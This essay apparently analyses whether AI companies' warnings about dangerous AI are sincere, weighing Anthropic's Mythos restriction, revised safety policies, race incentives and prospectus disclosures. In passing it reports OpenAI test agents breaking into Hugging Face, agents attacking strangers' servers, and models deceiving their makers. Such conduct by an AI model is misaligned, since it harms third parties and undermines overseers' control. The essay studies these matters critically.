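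Anthropic put a version called Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, it was the same underlying model as the restricted one, by then called Mythos 5, but with filters that passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of vetted users got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn said the company released Fable when it did because it felt more confident in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

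Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to the June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The next day Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access.

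Anthropic chose the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June, so they may be evidence of its beliefs. The shutdown that followed is not, because the government imposed it, but it does affect how to read the company's accounts.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Could the public buy a Mythos-class model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | | No |
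| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% | From 9 to 12 June |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% | Yes, from 1 July |

Anthropic grew faster in the quarter when the public could hardly buy a Mythos-class model. The growth rates come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The revenue figures come from the amended share-sale prospectus Anthropic filed on 2 November, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

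Two days after the announcement, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued that Anthropic was losing billions of dollars by holding Mythos back. Its yearly revenue rate had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later, which Wiblin took as a measure of the previous model's usefulness. Mythos had improved on that model by about twice as much as past trends predicted, so Wiblin expected that selling it would push the yearly rate "into the hundreds of billions". If the rate had risen to $200 billion immediately, the 63 days would have cost Anthropic (200 − 30) × 63/365, or about $29 billion.

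The later accounts don't support a number of that size. Fable was on sale every day from July to September, when Anthropic's revenue from all its products ran at a yearly rate of about $68 billion. Revenue that quarter was $5.4 billion higher than in the previous one, which gives a rough ceiling on the loss. If Fable caused the whole increase, it added about $59 million a day over the 92 days, and 63 days at that rate come to $3.7 billion. If it caused half, the loss was about $1.8 billion.

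The ceiling may be too low, because Mythos had less competition in April than Fable had in the summer. An unfiltered Mythos with no equal on the market could have earned more per day than Fable did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original prospectus, blamed the slower third quarter partly on a strong rival model from OpenAI, unpopular versions of Opus, and customers' trouble with Fable's data-retention terms. Still, a loss of a few billion dollars fits the accounts far better than one of $29 billion.

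Few offsetting gains reduce this cost by much. Customers who pay by usage and did their work with Opus in May had no reason to pay for it again in July, so Anthropic probably recovered little of the lost revenue later. Partners did not make up for it at first either, because Anthropic promised to cover the first $100 million of their costs. Glasswing therefore began as an expense, though it came to less than 1 percent of that quarter's revenue. By June, Glasswing had grown to roughly two hundred organisations.

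The publicity from the warning could have outweighed its cost to Anthropic. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was great brand-building and "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Sceptics went further. In response to claims like Wiblin's, they suggested that Anthropic might have published frightening results about a model it was not ready to sell to build demand for it before a share sale. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic said on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a share sale, eight weeks after announcing Mythos and eight days before releasing Fable.

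Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May. If the Mythos announcement caused even 1 percent of that rise, Anthropic's owners gained $5.85 billion from it, more than the $3.7 billion ceiling on lost sales. But the comparison should count only the gain from withholding Mythos, since releasing it in April would have impressed investors too. A company that cared only about its share price could have sold the best model in the world for most of the second quarter and reported the revenue in its prospectus. Anthropic instead showed investors first-half accounts with almost no Mythos-class sales. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger if Anthropic could not have sold Mythos widely in April.

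### Was there enough computing power to sell it?

Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs told Nolan in April that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to offer Mythos at scale. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* made a fuller version of this argument. A developer that already uses all its chips can serve a new model only by taking chips from an old one, so selling Mythos would have cost Anthropic some of its Opus sales.

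Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running Opus and $12 an hour running Mythos. A developer that withholds Mythos gives up $12 for every hour it could have rented out a spare chip to run it, but only $2 an hour if all its chips are busy running Opus. Early estimates suggested that Anthropic could charge about five times as much for Mythos as for Opus. If Mythos also needed five times the computing power per word, a chip would have earned the same from either model, and Anthropic, with no spare chips, would have lost nothing by withholding Mythos.

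OpenAI made this point to its own investors in a memo the week of the Mythos announcement. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* gave the subject line as "Compute is the ballgame". According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, measured by the electrical power the equipment can draw. In a line quoted by The Edge Singapore, OpenAI wrote, "That gap matters because compute is now a product constraint." OpenAI was approaching a share sale of its own, so it had a strong incentive to portray a rival's success as a shortage of compute.

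Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, since a company gains little by admitting that it can't meet demand. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift, Amodei told a developer conference in May that the company had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year but saw 80-fold growth in the first quarter. In February, he conceded that Anthropic was spending somewhat less on computing than some of its competitors, which he presented as prudence. By April, customers were complaining that Claude had become worse, and Stratechery judged that Anthropic was short of capacity for the models it already sold.

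Amodei has denied that Anthropic held Mythos back because of a shortage, but a company would deny this whether or not it was short of chips. The timing of the release doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic was bringing new capacity from SpaceX into use in May and June, just as it finished the filters that Penn credited for the release. It then spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, at prices well above those of its long contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million. So Anthropic could get more capacity by the summer, but at a price that would have reduced any profit from Mythos.

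Other facts are hard to explain by a chip shortage alone. A company that was short of chips and unworried about misuse would sell to whoever paid most, whatever their purpose. Anthropic chose partners by what they would use Mythos for and gave them $100 million of usage. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release of a product with advanced hacking skills, although it boasted of having capacity to spare. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic kept the unfiltered Mythos 5 restricted after it began selling Fable, which is the same model with filters and uses the same chips. The filters saved little computing power, since at least 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered them, and Penn admitted that they would block some harmless requests.

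Commercial motives could explain part of this. Rivals can "distil" a strong model by training a weaker one on its answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Stratechery argued that limiting access to Mythos would make it harder to copy and so protect Anthropic's prices. At release, Fable's filters covered requests that looked like distillation as well as those about weapons and hacking. But a fear of copying doesn't explain why a security firm could have an unfiltered model when a trusted hospital could not.

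Anthropic's records from before 7 April would settle most of this question. If the company had set aside chips for a general launch in the spring and cancelled it after seeing the hacking results, the chip shortage was not the reason it held the model back. If it had never planned to have the chips, it gave up little by issuing the warning. Outsiders could use the June shutdown as a cruder test. No customer was using Fable for nearly three weeks, so if chips were scarce, Anthropic should have been able to loosen its limits on older models during that time.

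On the public evidence, fear of misuse was probably a real reason for the restriction, and a shortage of chips probably lowered its cost. Suppose a sincere developer would have withheld Mythos with probability 0.95 regardless of its chip supply, and a strategic one with probability 0.25 if it had plenty of chips and 0.6 if it was short of them. The likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity is then 3.8 with plenty of chips and 1.6 with a shortage. An observer who thinks both cases equally likely should put the strategic developer's probability of withholding at 0.425, which gives a ratio of 2.2 and raises a 50 percent belief in Anthropic's sincerity to 69 percent. The nine-week restriction is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though weaker than Wiblin's figure of billions would suggest.

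### The Claude that stayed on the shelf in 2022

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, after comparable systems were public. In a brief on costly signals in AI, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treated Anthropic's delay as a signal of restraint that cost the company future revenue over time.

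Anthropic's delay may have cost it more than anything else it has done for caution, because ChatGPT became the product that most people think of when they think of AI. But hardly anyone foresaw that in the summer of 2022, not even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic could expect only the cost of holding back an unproven product from a market that barely existed, so its choice shows less willingness to accept losses for caution than the eventual loss suggests.

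Anthropic gained almost nothing from the 2022 delay. Few people outside the company knew about the model while Anthropic was holding it back, so the delay didn't attract press coverage or impress customers. A strategic developer has little reason to restrain itself in secret, which makes the delay clearer evidence of sincere precaution than the Mythos restriction. However, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for why it waited, and Anthropic gave its explanation in the month it began to sell Claude.

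The delay also supports Amodei's warnings about competition more than any claim about Claude's capabilities. Anthropic was worried about setting off a race among developers, and it could worry about that without thinking the 2022 model could do much damage by itself.

### OpenAI stops training

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

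The pause matched the claimed danger more closely than the other sacrifices did. OpenAI's warning was about what its models did during testing inside the company, which a training pause addresses directly. Anthropic withheld Mythos from customers, but its own engineers kept using it and told the company that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

A strategic company would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just attacked other companies, which could lead to lawsuits and official inquiries, and any firm would want to find the fault before another attack. If a sincere developer would pause with probability 0.95 and a strategic one with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, and the pause raises a 50 percent belief in sincerity to 54 percent. The pause would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it had lasted well beyond the repair,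 or if OpenAI had begun it before the breach became public.

Outsiders also can't tell how much OpenAI lost by pausing. A training pause doesn't remove a product from sale, and the chips it frees can serve paying customers or run other research. OpenAI does lose time on its next model, but how much depends on how long the pause lasted and how much of the training it covered. A company can call an interruption a pause whether it lasts a weekend or a few months.

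### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the lost contract was worth $200 million and that Anthropic told a federal court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk.

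The court fight is still going on. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked the label and the orders to stop using Claude, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely agreed with the company in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, however the litigation ends.

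The lost contract is small, at about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue over the first nine months of the year. The other losses are harder to estimate. A company suing over its losses has reason to put them high, and Anthropic's revenue kept rising steeply after the order. Anthropic may also have gained customers, because newspapers covered the fight as a story about a company that could be trusted. According to the essay, the market rewards this kind of restraint, which is public and involves a court case and a verdict, but cannot reward a decision about training that nobody sees.

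If the refusal did cost billions, that would show that Anthropic accepts losses rather than help with uses it thinks wrong. But a company could do that while believing its AI was perfectly safe, just as a printer can refuse to produce a racist leaflet without thinking ink is dangerous. The refusal therefore provides almost no direct evidence for Anthropic's claims about rogue swarms or hacking.

Anthropic's refusal can still be indirect evidence of sincerity if companies that accept losses for one principle are more honest in general. Suppose that 80 percent of such companies are sincere in their danger claims, compared with 40 percent of others, and that an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be either kind. The observer would then put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at 60 percent. If the refusal makes the observer 90 percent sure that Anthropic accepts losses for its principles,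 that chance rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76 percent. The increase depends on how closely accepting losses for a principle is linked to sincerity about danger, which nobody has measured.

The refusal also weakens David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators, because a company whose plan depended on the government's goodwill would be unlikely to choose to fight the Pentagon in court. But the refusal fits well with another strategic motive, that Anthropic wants businesses to see it as trustworthy.

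### When the price misleads

Companies can choose how to be cautious, and one that wants credit will choose precautions that customers notice. The precautions outsiders hear most about are therefore also the ones most likely to have gained the company at least as much as it gave up.

Many real costs never become public. A developer may spend two extra months on tests or drop a dangerous product at the planning stage, and neither will appear in a revenue table. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has many times given up revenue for its mission may be true, but outsiders have no list or accounts of those occasions. According to the CSET brief, commercial actors may also see costs differently from governments, so an act that looks costly to a regulator may look like routine quality control to the company, or the reverse.

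The same sacrifice is also weaker evidence of sincerity from a rich company than from a start-up. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The $3.7 billion ceiling on the cost of the Mythos delay is 2.5 percent of that, and the $100 million for partners is less than a tenth of 1 percent. A start-up with six months of money left can't afford to spend it on a reputation that will bring profit in three years, even if the return would be large. A rich company can, whether or not it believes its own warnings.

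Other companies believe the warnings but can't afford to act on them. Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and would still owe the money if it paused training. It is a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as having to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The law thus allows Anthropic to give up some profit, but the company would still have to meet its commitments. Mowshowitz thought the original prospectus downplayed Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety and left slowing development to the industry as a whole.

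More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged the same problem in a petition in the summer of 2026. They wrote that competition was too intense for any single laboratory to slow down on its own. If they are right, a unilateral pause is strong evidence of sincerity, but almost no developer will pause. Suppose a sincere developer would stop training alone with probability 0.1 and a strategic one with probability 0.02. An observer who was 50 percent confident that a developer was sincere would become 83 percent confident if it stopped, but would drop only to 48 percent if it continued.

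## Does the developer act as if its warning were true?

A company that believes its AI is dangerous should build, release and guard it differently from a company that doesn't. That belief should affect costly decisions like the Mythos restriction, and also how the company stores its models, who inside it may use them, and when it stops training.

To apply the test, an observer assumes the warning is true and works out what the company would then be foolish to do. A developer that calls its model an expert hacker should protect the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A developer that says its agents attack strangers' servers unprompted should monitor the agents its own staff use. Conduct is a mismatch if it would be reckless by the company's own account and the company could change it alone. Without the second condition, every company would fail the test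 until someone solved the whole industry's problem.

The wording of the warning matters too. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released its new model GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The release did not clearly contradict the warning, because Pachocki had not called the models on sale unsafe or asked for scaling to stop that week. A company can easily act consistently with a warning this loose, so passing this test is weak evidence that the warning is sincere.

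### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since 2023 developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Outsiders can compare these promises with each developer's later actions and promises.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) set up AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own safeguards. If Anthropic's models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place, the company would "pause the scaling" or delay release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

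In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. It foresaw one exception, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by British government proposals, the company called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

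| Version | If dangers outran safeguards, Anthropic would | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay release | None, except in a global emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Use interim measures of equal strength, or else stop | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | Decide case by case | Anthropic promises delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival is demonstrably safe |

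Anthropic loosened the details before it changed the main promise. It admitted four shortfalls in a review of its first year, including a round of tests finished three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the level 3 safeguards.

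After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to pause training of any model at least as capable as one whose security it had not yet brought up to standard. The company could try interim measures first, and it expected that with these it would rarely need anything stronger.

The unconditional promise ended on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, argues more fully that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry,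 and wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic may now also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, which is close to the argument it rejected in the 2023 footnote. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must approve the risk report that contains it. The new policy also strengthens the old reporting rules by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and show the full version to at least 200 employees.

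According to these texts, Anthropic loosened its pledge in 2024 and 2025 and dropped it in 2026. While the clause was in force, the company announced no pause under it. It did put the level 3 safeguards in place for Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them, which counts in its favour. Dropping the pledge was not strictly a breach, since the policy had always allowed the board to amend it. Even so, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

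The timing supports a sceptical reading. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was one of the old policy's thresholds. The next threshold, a dramatic speeding up of AI progress, required security good enough to stop thieves working for a state. A strategic company would drop a promise that was about to become expensive, but a sincere one might too if it feared falling behind. If the strategic company would do so with probability 0.9 and the sincere one with probability 0.5, an observer who was 50 percent confident of Anthropic's sincerity should lower that to 36 percent.

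### When the threshold arrived

Nine months later Anthropic reached the point where the old pledge would have mattered most. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had met its threshold for AI research. Under the July policy, a company can meet this threshold by expecting AI progress to run twice as fast as it would without much help from AI. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build, and said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

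The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to restrict further scaling until its security could stop state-level thieves. The current policy instead recommends that level of security for the industry. Anthropic itself promised to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and test its models for hidden bad behaviour.

Anthropic's response fell between the two. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main aims were to secure model weights and improve alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan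 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic had meanwhile moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

This conduct fits the warning well. Anthropic says it fears the theft of powerful models and the loss of control over them, and it stopped training to work on both. But under the 2025 promise it would have resumed when it met a written standard, and now it will resume when its managers are satisfied. The number of fixes shows real work, but also how many problems existed while the company was warning that its models might attract thieves.

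### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made similar promises in its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It said it would not release a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards, or keep developing one that it still rated "critical".

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that testing whether a model could spread disinformation had become voluntary, and that a new clause about competitors had drawn criticism. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

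These conditions make the clause less permissive than it sounds, and because OpenAI must announce any use of it, outsiders would know. But OpenAI decides whether each condition is met, and it will probably have an opportunity to use the clause. Suppose OpenAI has eight serious rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a risky system with weak safeguards. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. This also weakens Anthropic's promise to match its rivals if all of them are safe, because the chance that all eight avoid such a release is only 43 percent.

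*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the rewrite, found a more basic weakness. OpenAI had said little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also hadn't worked out how to respond to the most dangerous models, those rated "critical". Only hacking ability triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. That category covered the July 2026 break-in, which involved agents that were both good at hacking and badly behaved, but a model with modest hacking skills could deceive its makers without triggering those safeguards.

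OpenAI kept the framework when it wrote another, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. In the new document, the company says it will keep using the older one for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

### Scoring kept promises

Judging whether a company's record is unusual requires comparing it with others. Jennifer Wang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each of the eight commitments that the White House obtained from developers in 2023, then scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

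The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Of the eight, this is the most relevant to the test of sincerity, since theft matters more when a model is more dangerous. But a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, so a zero may reflect secrecy instead of neglect. A high score can also mislead, because a company with a large communications staff can document ordinary practices thoroughly.

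The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development, had outside experts grade seven developers on 33 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its planning against existential risks, even though several expected to build AI as capable as people within the decade. The grades need some discounting because they come from a campaigner, but it is harder to explain by bias why the company that warned most did best. Even so, the graders judged that Anthropic's plans fell far short of its warnings.

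### Others will build it anyway

Developers mainly answer the charge that a company afraid of AI would not build it by saying that if they stopped, others would carry on, probably with less care. Amodei also argues that Anthropic's example makes its rivals safer, in a "race to the top". He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

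The logic is the same as in a race between two companies that can each slow down or keep racing. The table shows how good each outcome is for a company that believes in the danger, with its own payoff listed first.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a company believes its own warning and has one rival in the same position. Racing gives the company a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. A company that sees no danger and cares only about income would also race. It might value both companies racing at 2 and both slowing at 1, because slowing would delay the income. Since both kinds of company race, the fact that a developer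 builds what it warns about has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which makes it almost no evidence of whether the warning is sincere.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to build AI that can do most mental work. The companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part.

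A company can join a race that it wishes nobody were running, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the company values a catastrophe at −100, and the chance of one is 50 percent if it stays out and 55 percent if it joins. Staying out is worth −50. If it joins, its expected loss from a catastrophe is 55. In the 45 percent of cases without a catastrophe, it has a one in three chance of a prize worth 60, which adds 9. Joining is worth −46, which is better than −50, so the company joins.

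The economists also found that a company can gain by committing itself to go more slowly, which never helps in the table. In their model, speed is a matter of degree, and rivals that feel less pressure also slow down. Suppose two companies each put 50 percent of their resources into speed, and each changes its share by 6 points whenever the other's changes by 10. If one commits itself to 40 percent, the other falls to 44. The first company becomes slightly less likely to win, but its rival becomes less likely to cause a disaster. Slowing therefore benefits a company when rivals respond strongly and a disaster would hurt everyone, but not when rivals ignore the change, as the one in the table does.

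A commitment can get rivals to slow down only if they believe it. Anthropic's 2023 pledge could have worked this way, but competitors would have seen that Anthropic's board could amend it, and by 2026 they would have been right to doubt it. A penalty that Anthropic couldn't remove would have given rivals more reason to slow down.

Another of the findings is that as more companies enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the chance of disaster rises. This weakens the usual defence, because a careful newcomer makes the race more dangerous just by entering and has to make up for that before it does any good. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead makes the race to the top work better but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards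 superintelligence as well as towards better safety, a poor exchange if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate. The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's existence has improved other companies' safety and how much sooner it brought them to their present abilities, neither of which anyone has measured.

### What still separates the two kinds of company

A company that races to build AI it calls dangerous may be sincere or strategic, but its other conduct during the race can show which. The most useful evidence is whether it takes precautions that make a disaster less likely without putting it far behind competitors, because competition doesn't excuse skipping them.

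Security spending is one sign that a developer believes its warning. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected level 3 security to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees. But any company guards trade secrets, so protection against outside thieves is only weak evidence that a developer fears its AI. Precautions against its own AI systems are more telling, because a company that thought its models harmless would have little reason to pay for them. Anthropic, for example, plans to record all critical AI development and search the records for signs that a model is misbehaving.

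Anthropic also sets itself public goals for this work. It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons. It had compared the system with the combined efforts of outsiders it paid for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic kept this promise, although it also chose the goal and judged the result.

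Limits on internal use are better evidence. Using a new model speeds up a company's research, and customers don't notice if staff stop using it, so restricting internal use earns little goodwill unless the company announces it. Such a restriction also bears directly on the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic let its engineers keep using Mythos, but in November 2026 it promised that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had held back full internal use of one frontier model.

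Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, which is 16 to 23 percent of the 60 to 90 days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, and said the company might lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström, a mathematician, supposes that a self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach the dangerous stage, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. By the company's own account, the gap between 14 and 60 days is a partial mismatch between its warning and its actions, though the AI race explains some of it.

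Offers to slow down if others do should in theory be the best way to tell a company that fears the danger from one that cares only about income. Under a binding agreement, either both companies slow down or both race. Signing raises the payoff from 1 to 3 for the company that fears the danger and lowers it by 1 for the one that cares only about income. However, a company in the lead might still sign out of self-interest, to preserve its lead.

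An offer is much weaker evidence than a signature. Suppose the strategic company gains 0.2 in publicity from making an offer and loses 1 if the offer is accepted. It will make the offer whenever it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 20 percent. Many of the industry's offers came when acceptance was similarly unlikely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules. The next month Amodei and Pachocki signed the employees' petition, which, according to Fortune (2026), asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", so an executive who had expected that answer risked little by asking.

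Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is worth more in principle, because no rival has to agree to it. It applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The leading companies are only a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom meet both conditions.

The race argument can excuse almost any conduct. A company can use it to justify releasing a model early, shortening its tests, or dropping a promise to pause, and a cynical company would use the same words as a frightened one. The argument is more than an excuse only if the company sets a limit that outsiders can observe. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but outsiders cannot see when it believes that. He also said that Anthropic would extend its training delay beyond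 January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Outsiders could test that promise if the company published, before January, the standard its progress has to meet.

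## Does it tell investors, regulators and the public the same thing?

A developer that believes its danger claim should be willing to repeat it to people who would rather not hear it. A strategic developer has reason to adjust the claim to suit each audience. Investors want a product that will earn money for years, business customers want one that won't embarrass them, and regulators may give more say over the rules to a company that sounds both worried and responsible. Comparing what a developer tells each audience can show whether it softens the warning when a strong one would hurt its interests.

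### Where the law punishes a false story

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that buyers read, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement misstated a material fact or left out one that they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Deliberately lying in the statement is also a crime.

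Advertising falls under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Here too the company's intentions don't matter, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or an omission deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, though it is hard to prove that an inflated forecast was a lie. Essays and speeches to diplomats carry less legal risk. Once a company's shares are publicly traded, investors can sue over its false public statements, but they must show intent to deceive or recklessness.

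### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026 ahead of its first sale of shares to the public, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk factors section, which lists what could go wrong for shareholders, took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors in its own prospectus.

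In Axios' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, 50,400 in those of the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of fear, since Quantinuum's section is also long and few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, similarly noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The extinction warning was new, however, and Mills called it a first in modern history.

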